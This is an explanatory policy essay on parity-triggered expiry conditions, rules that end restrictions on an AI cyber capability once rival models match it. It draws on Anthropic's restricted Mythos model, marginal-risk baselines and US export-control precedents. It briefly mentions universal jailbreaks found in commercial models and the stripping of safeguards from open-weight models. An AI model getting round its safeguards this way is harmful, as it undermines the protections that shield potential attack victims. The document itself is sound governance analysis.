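# Ending restrictions on AI capabilities when rival models catch up

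## What is a parity-triggered expiry condition?

A parity-triggered expiry condition, or parity trigger, is a rule, set in advance, that ends or loosens a restriction on an AI capability once someone else offers a comparable model. The restrictions it would apply to are recent. In 2026 two leading AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, limited their best tools for finding and exploiting software flaws to customers they had vetted, and Anthropic said publicly that it expected rivals to have similar tools within months.

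### Closed models, open weights and vetted users

How a developer distributes a model determines whether it can restrict anything. A closed model runs on machines that the developer or its cloud partners control, and customers use it through a website or a programming interface. The developer can monitor what customers do and, as Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues note in *Beyond Release* (2025), block any of them at any time. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the parameters, which are the numbers that training produces. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how users then tend to retrain the model, remove its protections, compress it, merge it with other models and upload the results, and how the developer cannot recall any of these versions.

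Safeguards are measures that limit misuse of a model, such as refusals, account bans, monitoring, and classifiers (separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests). Vetted access is limited to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Developers often relax safeguards for these users. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, OpenAI gives approved security researchers a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails.

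Claude Mythos Preview made this arrangement widely known. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026 and declined to sell it to the public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, and in many cases turn them into working attacks with little human steering. Outside testers found that it could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that they estimated would take an expert over ten hours. About 50 organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, got access through Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, but only for cybersecurity work. Classifiers monitored for uses such as writing computer worms, but Anthropic did not set them to block anything because it had already vetted the users. Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold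 the model. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's red team, expected other companies to release similarly powerful models in six to 18 months.

### Four ways to end a restriction

The simplest way to end a restriction is to set a date. The June 2026 US executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) includes a short time limit of this kind. According to the law firm Pillsbury, federal agencies may have a new frontier model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyzes a general version, in which selected defenders get a model immediately and everyone else gets it at a preset time. In Commey's model, the defenders have a real head start only if they finish deploying their protection before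 the preset time and before capable attackers find a substitute. The date is fixed without regard to when either of these happens, and a rival's model may appear a week after the restriction begins or a year after it ends.

A scheduled review sets a deadline for a decision without determining the outcome. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, proposed something similar in 2024. It wanted the federal government to keep collecting evidence on open-weight models, including how far they trailed proprietary ones, and to compare that evidence with set thresholds. The proposal concerned when the government should change its approach to open models, so it isn't a precedent for lifting a restriction, but the process would be much the same.

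Anthropic tied general release to the readiness of safeguards. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026), the company said it would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. On June 9 it launched a public model with safeguards it considered robust enough. When this kind of restriction ends depends on the developer's engineering and on its own assessment of that engineering.

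The remaining way to end a restriction is to wait until rival models catch up, which happens often enough to make this a practical condition. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes how, during 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic pulled ahead with new closed models and the Chinese company DeepSeek came back into close range with an update to its open-weight model R1. OpenAI used a related comparison that year when it decided whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* recounts that the company trained copies of the model to perform malicious tasks, concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available, and released it. That was a single decision about a model not yet released, whereas a parity trigger commits the developer or regulator in advance to lifting a restriction already in force, when the rival model may not yet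 exist.

A developer can forecast that rivals will catch up without committing to lift its restrictions when they do. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described Glasswing as a window in which defenders could fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. On that account, the window stops being useful once similar models arrive, but Anthropic did not promise to lift the restriction at that point.

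### The parts of a trigger

An exact definition needs a little notation. Let M be the restricted model, and let S(X) be the score of a model X on an agreed test of the restricted capability. Let m be a margin fixed in advance, and let K be the class of outside models that count as comparators, meaning models against which the judge may compare M. The trigger fires on the first day on which some model X in K satisfies

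S(X) ≥ S(M) − m.

Parity here means that a rival matches M in the restricted capability, to within the margin, even if it is worse than M at everything else. A rival that beats M in that capability also satisfies the condition.

A working rule must specify more than the inequality, and nearly every detail could be set differently. A hypothetical rule might restrict the use of M for exploit development to vetted users until 30 days after agency A finds that an open-weight model scores within five points of M on test T, or until January 1, 2028, whichever comes first, unless A extends the restriction for a published reason.

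The rule names "exploit development" specifically because a model can be good at some kinds of hacking and not others. Mythos Preview completed the corporate network exercise but failed another that simulated an operational technology environment, the kind of system that runs industrial equipment. Commey likewise counts a substitute as adequate only for a specified capability, so a model might replace another for discovering flaws but not for autonomous intrusion. If a rule referred only to "cyber capability", it would be unclear which of these a rival had to match.

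The size of the margin can determine how long a restriction lasts. CyberGym is a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent must reproduce known flaws in open-source software. Anthropic reported scores of 0.83 for Mythos Preview and 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, a model it already sold to the public. With a margin of 0.05, a rival would need to score 0.78 to end the restriction. With a margin of 0.20, it would need only 0.63, which is below Opus 4.6's score, so the restriction might end within a day. A benchmark can also be too easy to separate the strongest models. On Cybench, Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran, on every attempt. Once several models can do that, their scores will tie even if their capabilities differ.

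Drafters can also leave the standard undefined. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models covered closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities but did not clearly define the phrase. A parity trigger worded this way would let whoever applied it decide what counts as parity.

That person or body is the judge, which here is agency A. The judge could instead be the developer or an outside evaluator. In the gpt-oss case, OpenAI judged its own model, and Transformer objected that it had relied on internal frameworks without external oversight and had measured itself against a standard that kept changing.

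The condition also specifies what happens once the judge finds parity. Under automatic lapse, the restriction ends immediately. Under a presumption of lapse, it ends unless someone shows, within a set time, why it should continue. Under a duty to review, the judge or the developer only has to reconsider it. If no one acts after the finding, the restriction ends under either form of lapse but stays under a duty to review, so a developer that wanted to keep its restriction would have good reason to prefer the duty to review.

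The invented rule ends with a backstop date and an override. Without a backstop, a restriction on a capability that nobody else reproduces would last forever. Some backstops end the restriction outright, while others only force a decision on renewal. An override lets the judge keep the restriction after the trigger has fired, for instance if the rival's model has since gone off the market or if defenders are still repairing a serious flaw. If the grounds for an override are loose enough, the rule is in effect a scheduled review.

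### "Any competitor has it" and "anyone can download it"

Suppose a developer restricts a model in April. In July a second company finishes an equally capable model and offers it only to its own vetted customers. In December a third company publishes the weights of another equally capable model. A rule that counts any competitor's model ends the restriction in July, while an otherwise identical rule that counts only open-weight models ends it in December. The narrower rule can never end the restriction earlier, because the broader rule also counts competitors' open-weight models.

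It is uncertain how long the difference lasts in practice. *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* quotes a forecast that other models will match the Mythos class within months, and open-source ones slightly later. But the more serious difference is who has gained the capability by the time the restriction ends. In July, a criminal who could not pass either company's vetting has gained nothing. This situation is plausible, since Axios reported in April 2026 that OpenAI was finalizing a model similar to Mythos and would release it only to a small set of companies. If both developers had adopted the looser wording, each one's restricted model would have been grounds for lifting the restriction on the other's.

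A rule could also count closed models that anyone can buy access to without vetting. These are less permanent comparators than downloaded models, because their owner or a government can withdraw access. In 2026, for example, the US government temporarily suspended access to two of Anthropic's models.

Even when anyone can download a model, not everyone can afford to run it. Solaiman and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that running DeepSeek's v3 model locally took eight high-end graphics processors, costing at least $256,000, excluding servers. Users can rent such hardware, and smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek's could run on a personal computer, though with weaker performance. Someone drafting an expiry condition might therefore consider how much a matching model costs to run, as well as whether it is publicly available to download.

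### Ending vetted access without removing safeguards

A developer can lift a restriction on who may use a model and still keep its safeguards on. On June 9, Anthropic launched one underlying model in two forms. It released Claude Fable 5 for general sale with classifiers that pass requests about cybersecurity, and most about biology and chemistry, to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. It released Claude Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, to the vetted Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows the same division still in place in November.

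In Anthropic's tests, which involved no attempts to evade the safeguards, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. The public could therefore buy the model without getting the capability that had led Anthropic to restrict its predecessor. A parity trigger must specify whether it ends restrictions on access to the model or on the capability. If it covers only access, a developer could comply by selling something like Fable 5, and an unvetted security researcher who wanted help with exploit development would be no better off. Ending restrictions on the capability also requires the developer to remove the classifiers that block such requests.

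A developer can also partially lift a restriction. Since August 2026, business customers of Claude Security have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest repairs, but they cannot prompt the model directly. A developer could also stop blocking requests but continue to monitor them, as Anthropic did with its first Mythos partners. Publishing the weights would be the fullest release, but a parity trigger need not require it, even when the comparison model is open-weight.

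Commentators disagree about how much one model's safeguards are worth once a rival catches up. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* argues that safeguards can work as a strategy only if every model with the dangerous capability has them, including Chinese open-source models. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can strip the default protections from an open-weight model, but that these protections may still deter opportunists. The same could be true of a closed model when an equally capable model without safeguards is available online. The closed model's classifiers would not stop a capable attacker, but they might deter someone unwilling to find and run the alternative.

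## Does an equal model elsewhere remove the reason for a restriction?

The case for parity triggers rests on an argument from availability:

1. A restriction is worth having only for the harm it prevents.
2. If misusers can get the same capability elsewhere, the restriction prevents little harm.
3. It still costs legitimate users something.
4. So it should end once an equal model is available elsewhere.

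*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) notes that by October 2025, the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic both included a version of the argument that an equal model elsewhere removes the reason for a restriction. The argument is clearly appealing, because a security researcher who can't pass the vetting goes without a useful tool, while the criminal the developer wanted to stop has downloaded a different model.

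As stated, though, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A restriction that prevents little harm still prevents some, and it should end only if its drawbacks outweigh that benefit. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a restricted model M if they could, and 900 of them would manage just as well with the outside model. The restriction now stops 100 people instead of 1,000. That's probably not worth shutting out thousands of honest researchers if each of the 100 might deface a website, but it could be if each might disable a hospital network.

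An equal model elsewhere also reduces the harm a restriction does to legitimate users, because they can switch too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself during a breach. A defender who can switch loses only the difference between M and the substitute. Parity therefore weakens both the case for the restriction and the case against it, and the argument for ending the restriction works only if its benefit shrinks by more than its harm. That may well happen, because many companies have rules about which software their staff may run, while criminals can switch freely. But an unskilled criminal may find switching harder than a security firm does, which would favor keeping the restriction.

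### What misusers gain from a second source

Williams and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out three conditions that must hold for misuse risk to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to a competitor's level. Misusers must know that the competitor's model can help them, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. The first may fail, for example, if a would-be attacker has tried only the best-known model and never learns that an obscure one could have helped.

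Two models with identical scores may still solve more tasks together than either does alone. If M and its comparator each solve 80 of 100 hacking tasks, and their failures are unrelated, someone with both can expect to solve 96. The gain is smaller if models tend to fail on the same hard tasks, as they probably do. Total scores don't show this gain, but a judge could measure it by counting the tasks that M solves and the comparator doesn't.

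A second source may also be cheaper, easier to use or more reliable. Solaiman and colleagues point out that a good interface lets people with few computer skills generate harmful material. Lifting the restriction on a polished closed model could therefore help misusers who could never get an open-weight model running. The open model can be cheaper, though. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put the cost of running GLM-5.2 at roughly half that of its leading American rivals. An organized criminal group would probably prefer the downloaded model, which nobody monitors, even if it were somewhat harder to use. The objection is strongest for capabilities that let unskilled people do serious damage.

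An equally capable model with strong safeguards may give misusers almost no help. The nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow help with exploit development, so a misuser might not need to remove them. A rule that lifted a restriction because Opus 4.7 had the same capability would treat that capability as available when most misusers couldn't use it.

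Defenders of such a rule could answer that safeguards on closed models can be bypassed. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals on many topics) in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. That's a fair point, but the developer of a closed model can patch them. It seems more sensible to measure what testers can get out of the comparator with its safeguards on, including through any jailbreaks that still work.

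An equal model elsewhere does not remove the reason for a restriction if that model is also restricted. In August 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that only selected security partners could use it, so people outside that group could not misuse it at that point.

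When two developers each restrict an equal model and nobody else has one, the two restrictions together keep the capability from misusers. If either developer lifts its restriction on the assumption that the other's model already makes the capability available, misusers get it for the first time, and the remaining restriction becomes almost useless. US export law guards against a similar error by counting a foreign product as available only if buyers can get it in sufficient quantity.

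### Preparation time and norms

A restriction can be useful for reasons other than the misuse it blocks on a given day. Anthropic set up Glasswing to give defenders time to prepare with the capability before it is available without safeguards. Once it is, keeping M restricted gives them no more preparation time. That time is also getting shorter. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber capability by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for models released between January and September 2025.

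Defenders may still be behind when the open model arrives. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes an October in which a series of newly discovered critical flaws, including some in PHP and GitLab, strained the people who respond to attacks. Another strong hacking tool might do more harm in a month like that than after the repairs, though it might also speed up the repairs. If the worry is a temporary backlog, a short delay or an override would address it better than refusing to count the open model at all.

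Lambert had earlier made the bolder claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. Lambert's evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and more than a month after Z.ai published its weights there was little public sign of change. After October, Lambert largely stood by this but was nervous about it. The claim is about how dangerous the capability is, which can be seen from what happens after an open release. It is easy to confuse with the argument from availability, which is about how much harm a second, equal model would add. If Lambert is right, the restriction on Mythos never prevented very much, and nobody needed to wait for parity to lift it. If Lambert is wrong and GLM-5.3 turns out to do great harm, an equal model might still add little to that harm.

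The effect on norms is harder to assess. A developer that restricts a dangerous model may encourage others to do the same, and Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 looks somewhat like an example. But Z.ai may have had its own reasons, and it published the weights soon afterwards. Williams and colleagues worry that when companies measure themselves against competitors, the least responsible one sets the standard for the rest, and a single defection can lead several companies to lower their safeguards at once. This is a real drawback of a parity trigger, though a norm that only one company still follows may not influence anyone.

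### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Policy writers usually discuss these questions in terms of marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with other available tools. Let W be the set of tools that misusers have, and R(W) the total risk when they have them. The marginal risk of releasing M is

R(W together with M) − R(W).

The marginal risk of M depends heavily on the baseline, W. Suppose, using invented figures, that the yearly chance of a serious cyberattack is 2% in a world without AI and 6% with the models on the market, as misusers really use them. Suppose also that it would be 10% if every misuser used the model on the market that helps them most, and 10% after the general release of M. Then the marginal risk of M is eight percentage points compared with the world without AI, four compared with the market as misusers really use it, and zero compared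 with the case where they all use the most helpful model.

We learn very little about M from the zero because it comes from assuming that every misuser already knows about the worst model and can use it. Anyone arguing from availability has to prove that assumption.

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers compare models with different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model or a competitor's. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a world without language models as its baseline. It breaks an attack into steps, estimates each step for that world from historical frequencies and past incidents, and then works out how much language models add.

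In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) describe two types of baseline for measuring marginal risk. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming 2023-level technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which type the developers meant. They worry that, with a post-AI baseline, the risk each model adds can look acceptable while the combined risk from all models becomes unacceptable.

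*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparing a model with every other available model, because models that lack sufficient safeguards and can cause significant harm are already widespread. That may be right for judging how dangerous a model is, but it seems wrong for deciding whether to lift a restriction, because the effect of lifting it depends on what would-be misusers already have.

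Other industries rarely set safety standards by comparison with competitors. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulation has a relative standard, known by its French initials as GAMAB, under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But GAMAB uses good existing practice as the minimum, so standards tend to rise as practice improves. Under a worst-model baseline, any product may be as dangerous as the most dangerous one already on sale.

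Marginal risk also looks smallest when total risk is highest. An example in the discussion under the blog post *Marginal risk is BS* has three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. With two of them, the chance of at least one disaster is 96%, and the third raises it to 99.2%. The third developer's marginal risk is therefore only 3.2 percentage points, although it would add 80 if it were the only developer.

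### How small increases add up

Suppose a rule lets each release add up to 5% to the risk of the riskiest model already available. The first release may carry 1.05 times the starting risk. If it does, it becomes the riskiest available model, so the second may carry 1.05 × 1.05 times the starting risk. After ten releases the limit is 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, times the starting risk. After fifteen it has more than doubled, even though each developer added only 5%.

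A parity trigger's margin can cause the same drift. With a margin of 0.05, a rival's public model that scores 0.78 ends the restriction on a model that scores 0.83. Once that model is public, it ends the restriction on one that scores 0.88, which then ends the restriction on one that scores 0.93. No developer has released anything above 0.78 except by relying on the trigger. Setting the margin at zero would prevent this, but small testing errors could then decide whether a restriction ends. Drafters could also exclude any model released through a parity trigger from later comparisons, but those comparisons would then leave out a model that misusers can get.

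A fixed baseline stops the drift by comparing every release with the risk at the start. If each release must stay within 1.05 times that risk, the tenth faces the same limit as the first. A cap on total risk lets increases accumulate up to a limit. With a cap at 1.25 times the starting level, four successive 5% increases would bring the risk to about 1.22 times that level, and a fifth would exceed the cap.

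Both the fixed baseline and the cap have a drawback, because developers who aren't bound by them may ignore them. Suppose somebody publishes an open-weight model with 1.5 times the starting risk. Under the fixed baseline, M might stay restricted permanently even if lifting the restriction would add almost no risk, and legitimate users would be worse off. A cap can prevent total risk from rising gradually, but in this case the open model has already pushed the total above the limit. The cap then forbids every further release that adds any risk, and the total still stays above the limit.

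Someone also has to set the cap and measure risk against it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) observes that AI companies often decide for themselves how much risk is tolerable. Williams and colleagues add that total risk is harder to estimate than marginal risk, since catastrophes are rare and evidence about them is thin. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) propose categories based on expected harm, with the required responses to each specified in advance. That would at least fix the limits before a company has a particular model to sell. Alaga and Chen ask only that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about risk factors, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

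A parity trigger should probably use two baselines. The models on the market, as misusers actually use them, are the right comparison for deciding whether lifting one restriction would add harm. A fixed baseline, published alongside the first, would show how far the market baseline has drifted. If risk measured against the fixed baseline passed a preset level because of an open-weight model, keeping the restriction would do little to lower that risk, and governments would have to consider other options, such as more money for defense or rules on open-weight releases.

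### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The argument from availability has an older moral form. In 2002 Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, said that if Britain stopped supplying arms, someone else would supply them (quoted in Butterflies and Wheels, *If I don't do it somebody else will*). Philosophers call situations like this no-difference cases. *The Difference We Make* (Forcehimes and Semrau, 2015) describes the difficulty they pose for theories that judge an act by its consequences: people could limit climate change by acting together, but each person's contribution seems to change nothing.

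In the classic treatment, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but correctly points out that someone else would take the job. If that excuse works, it seems to work for a hired killer too, yet Glover thinks anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences will find it very hard to refute. Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help, because the act, fully described, is "taking the job when someone equally qualified would otherwise take it", and everyone doing that changes nothing either.

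Glover responds by looking for consequences that the excuse leaves out. By refusing, the scientist may discourage colleagues from such work and be free to do something more useful. One person's choice can also influence other people's in a "spiral", as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. The race to lower safeguards that worries Williams and colleagues would be such a spiral. Glover concedes that these effects may not outweigh the needs of an obscure scientist with a large family and little chance of another job.

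In one of Glover's examples, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of a hundred plates. Each plate holds a hundred beans, and nobody could notice the loss of one, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, even if that share is imperceptible. Drift puts developers in the same position when ten of them each add 5%.

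In an election, by contrast, an extra vote for a candidate who has already won adds nothing to the result. A second release is like that extra vote if all the harm comes from the capability being available at all. If the harm grows as the capability becomes better known and easier to use, each release adds some harm, like taking more beans. For cyber capabilities, the doubts about awareness and switching suggest that a second release does add harm, although the amount may be small.

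Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argues that an arms dealer has to justify or excuse his own deals even if he is right that the world would contain just as many without him. He would answer for other dealers' sales at most as an accomplice. Gardner doesn't rule out that keeping worse dealers out of the market could justify a sale, so it still matters how much dealing there would be on each side of that comparison, and how bad it would be.

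Glover had already doubted that one's own part in a wrong should carry so much weight. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives and offer to free nineteen if a visitor shoots one. A visitor who refuses kills no one, but all twenty captives die. A developer could make a similar mistake by keeping M restricted purely to avoid any part in misuse, and so denying it to hospitals that could have used it to find their own flaws.

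MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, defends the excuse within limits. An engineer joins a petrochemical company to give much of the salary to charity. If the engineer's replacement would have caused at least as much pollution, nobody is worse off and the charities gain. MacAskill does not extend this to jobs such as hit man. If the choice changes who suffers without reducing the total harm, MacAskill requires that the harm be an unintended side effect and that the good be significantly greater. Lifting a restriction probably falls under this stricter test, since criminals using M may attack different people than criminals using the open model would. The gain to legitimate users would then have to be significantly greater than the harm.

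A parity trigger improves on the arms dealer's excuse in one respect. The dealer predicts that someone else will make the sale if he doesn't, and he has a financial interest in believing it. Under a parity trigger, a developer has to wait until someone else has made the capability available without safeguards, so the first developer to do that can't appeal to the trigger.

A company can be responsible for a harm that would have happened without it. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who works at five asbestos mines over a career, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable for failing to protect the worker. AI companies might face similar claims, although Williams and colleagues do not attempt a full legal analysis. They think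 the case would be particularly strong against a company that recognized a risk, introduced safeguards and then weakened them because of a competitor. A company that lifts a restriction and its safeguards under a parity trigger would fit that description, and its written rule would show that it had foreseen the risk.

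## How have governments run such triggers for exports and satellites?

The United States has had a parity trigger in its export law since 1977. According to *Export Controls* (1988), a report by the congressional audit office GAO, Congress told the president that year to stop controlling goods that the Soviet bloc could freely get from other countries, unless national security required it. The reasoning was that an American embargo on a machine Moscow could buy elsewhere lost American firms sales and denied the Soviet military nothing. The export procedure proved slow and is now rarely used. In 2020 the government applied a similar idea to commercial imaging satellites, in a rule that combines a parity trigger with time limits.

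### How a foreign availability claim works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, sets out the export procedure in *Part 768* of its regulations. Part 768 covers foreign availability, the finding that buyers can get a controlled item from non-US sources in comparable quality and sufficient quantity. It applies only to national security controls, so the government can still refuse a license for foreign policy reasons.

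Anyone may claim at any time that a controlled item is available abroad. If BIS refuses an exporter's license application, the exporter has 90 days to ask for a narrower ruling on that one sale. Technical advisory committees, which specialize in particular kinds of goods and advise the government on them, may certify that an item is available to "controlled countries", a list that includes China, Russia and North Korea. The Secretary of Commerce can also open a case without being asked.

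Claimants should name the foreign product and its maker, describe its performance and explain how the country in question can get it. BIS accepts catalogs, manuals, trade articles, photographs, sales receipts, eyewitness depositions and samples of the product, but one such item is usually not enough to prove any of the criteria. There are four, and a claim has to meet them all:

- **Available in fact.** The country makes the item itself or can get it from a third country.
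- **Non-US source.** The supplier is outside US jurisdiction.
- **Sufficient quantity.** There is enough of the item to make the US control ineffective. For a controlled country, this means enough to meet its military needs.
- **Comparable quality.** The item has the characteristics that the US control list specifies, and resembles the American product in function, technological approach, performance, service life and anything else relevant to the purpose of the control.

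The first criterion has an exception. For countries not on the controlled list, an item ordinarily doesn't count as available if buyers need a national security license, or something similar, from a government that cooperates with the United States on export controls. If an ally makes an equally good machine but sells it only under such a license, the American restriction stays because the two governments' restrictions still work together.

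The Secretary has four months to decide a private claim and five to publish the result, and must decide on a committee's certification within 90 days. Cases that the Secretary opens have no deadline. No deadline applies to a claim until BIS decides that it has enough evidence to open an assessment, which can take some time.

If the Secretary finds foreign availability, BIS must remove the license requirement unless the president intervenes. It must also remove national security controls on similar but less capable items, so exporters don't have to prove foreign availability again for each one.

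The president can override the finding by determining that lifting the control would harm national security. In cases that began with a private claim, the government must then publish the basis for the decision and an estimate of its economic impact. The president must also negotiate with the supplying countries' governments to end the foreign supply. An override lasts six months, and the president can extend it by up to twelve more after certifying to Congress that the talks are making progress. If the talks fail, BIS must lift the control. A claimant can appeal a negative finding but not an override.

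This is a strong form of parity trigger. A positive finding leads to decontrol by default, and anyone who wants to keep the restriction has to act, give reasons and accept a limit of 18 months. But when the government moved certain encryption products from the munitions list to the ordinary control list in 1996, it exempted them from mandatory foreign availability reviews. Encryption software resembles AI models more than machine tools do because, like model weights, it is easy to copy and send abroad.

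### Sixteen months instead of ninety days

By July 1987 Commerce had opened 35 assessments and completed nine. Two ended in decontrol. In three, Commerce concluded that existing rules had never required a license, and in four it found no foreign availability. Commerce had set itself a 90-day standard for private claims, and the law set the same limit for committee certifications, but GAO calculated that the nine completed cases took 16 months on average. One unfinished case had been open for 47 months.

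Much of the delay came from gathering evidence. Commerce took a median of seven months, and 28 months in one case, to prepare a first draft. Foreign manufacturers' data was often proprietary, and the office responsible had only 19 staff in May 1987.

The rest came largely from disagreement with the Defense Department. The law required Commerce to consult Defense but not to get its agreement. GAO nevertheless found that Commerce was reluctant to publish findings that Defense opposed, though Commerce denied this. Defense often disputed findings that an item was available but had never disputed a finding that an item was unavailable. The two departments also disagreed about how to share evidence. Commerce declined to photocopy entire case files and invited Defense to read them at Commerce's offices, but Defense said it lacked the resources to do so.

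A control stayed in force until Commerce published a finding, so delay helped anyone who wanted to keep it. By then, both houses of Congress had passed bills to reverse this for claims from license applicants. If Commerce missed a deadline of 180 days in the House bill, or 120 in the Senate's, the exporter would no longer need a license. The Defense Department objected that strategic goods could leave the country without proper analysis. Part 768 now sets a four-month deadline but specifies no consequence for missing it.

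A positive finding did not always end the delay. The first decontrol under the procedure concerned automatic wafer saws. Commerce published its finding on July 8, 1986, and six days later dropped the license requirement for sales to non-communist countries. Sales to the Soviet bloc also needed the agreement of COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated their controls. That agreement took until March 18, 1987, including two months that Commerce and Defense spent settling differences over the instructions to the US delegation. In June 1987, the president declined to override a finding on jig grinders, a kind of precision machine tool, but further disputes between agencies kept Commerce from publishing it until December.

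### Desktop computers in 1989

The best-known case was much quicker, at least once it became public. On July 18, 1989, Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher announced that the United States would ease controls on selling desktop computers to the Soviet bloc. The Christian Science Monitor's *US EASES CURBS ON COMPUTER EXPORTS TO EAST BLOC* (1989) reported that the machines included the Apple Macintosh Plus and IBM AT-compatible computers.

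There was strong evidence that similar computers were available elsewhere. An official told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that suppliers in 11 countries offered them, and that there was evidence of assembly in Hungary and Czechoslovakia. An article published by the American Institute of Physics listed Taiwan, India, Brazil and China as sources of computers that had reached the Soviet bloc. None of the four belonged to COCOM, so its members could not have cut off the supply by tightening their own rules.

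Defense Secretary Richard Cheney told a news conference the next day that he disapproved. The Commerce Department went ahead anyway. Its final order went beyond the announcement by adding laptops and more powerful versions of IBM's PS/2, according to Tech Insider's *U.S. Adds Laptop Computers to Listing Of Products That Can Be Sold*. Compute!'s *PC Glasnost* (1989) reported that COCOM lifted its own restrictions effective August 15, four weeks after Mosbacher's announcement.

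Time's *O.K. to Log On, Comrades* noted that the decision left the Macintosh II and IBM models with Intel's faster 80386 processor under strict control. Commerce could later raise the limit as foreign machines improved. Under the same administration, Tech Monitor reported, the department lifted license requirements for computers rated below 67 million theoretical operations per second, up from 12.5 million. This did not automatically apply to the former communist states, but US law required the government to act alone if COCOM failed to agree within four months, so the allies could only delay a decontrol.

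### A procedure that few companies use

The procedure still exists, but hardly anyone seems to use it. In *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2016), a notice about the paperwork it expected to collect, the Department of Commerce put the number of respondents at two, with an average of 255 hours' work each. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Assessments Q&A Guidance* mentions a single past case, a 2014–2015 assessment concerning China. Companies may think a claim isn't worth the effort. In the 1980s, company officials and committee members warned that industry would not actively use the program unless it led to decontrol.

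Its legal standing has also weakened. Both Part 768 and the guidance still cite the Export Administration Act of 1979 as their authority. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 repealed most of that law but kept existing regulations in force. The 2018 act also provides for a process to assess foreign availability, but it omits the old deadlines and the limits on the president's override. BIS therefore still accepts claims, but it is uncertain whether a company could make the government meet the four-month deadline or lift a control after 18 months.

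### Three tiers for imaging satellites

Private companies need a license from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), another Commerce agency, to operate imaging satellites from the United States. For years NOAA attached permanent conditions to these licenses to protect national security, such as limits on image detail. This worked reasonably well when American firms were often the only source, but by 2020 more than 40 other countries had imaging satellites. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the final rule that replaced the old system, gives the example of radar satellites, which can take images through cloud and at night. American operators could not produce radar images with detail finer than 0.5 meters, while some foreign competitors sold images at 0.24 meters.

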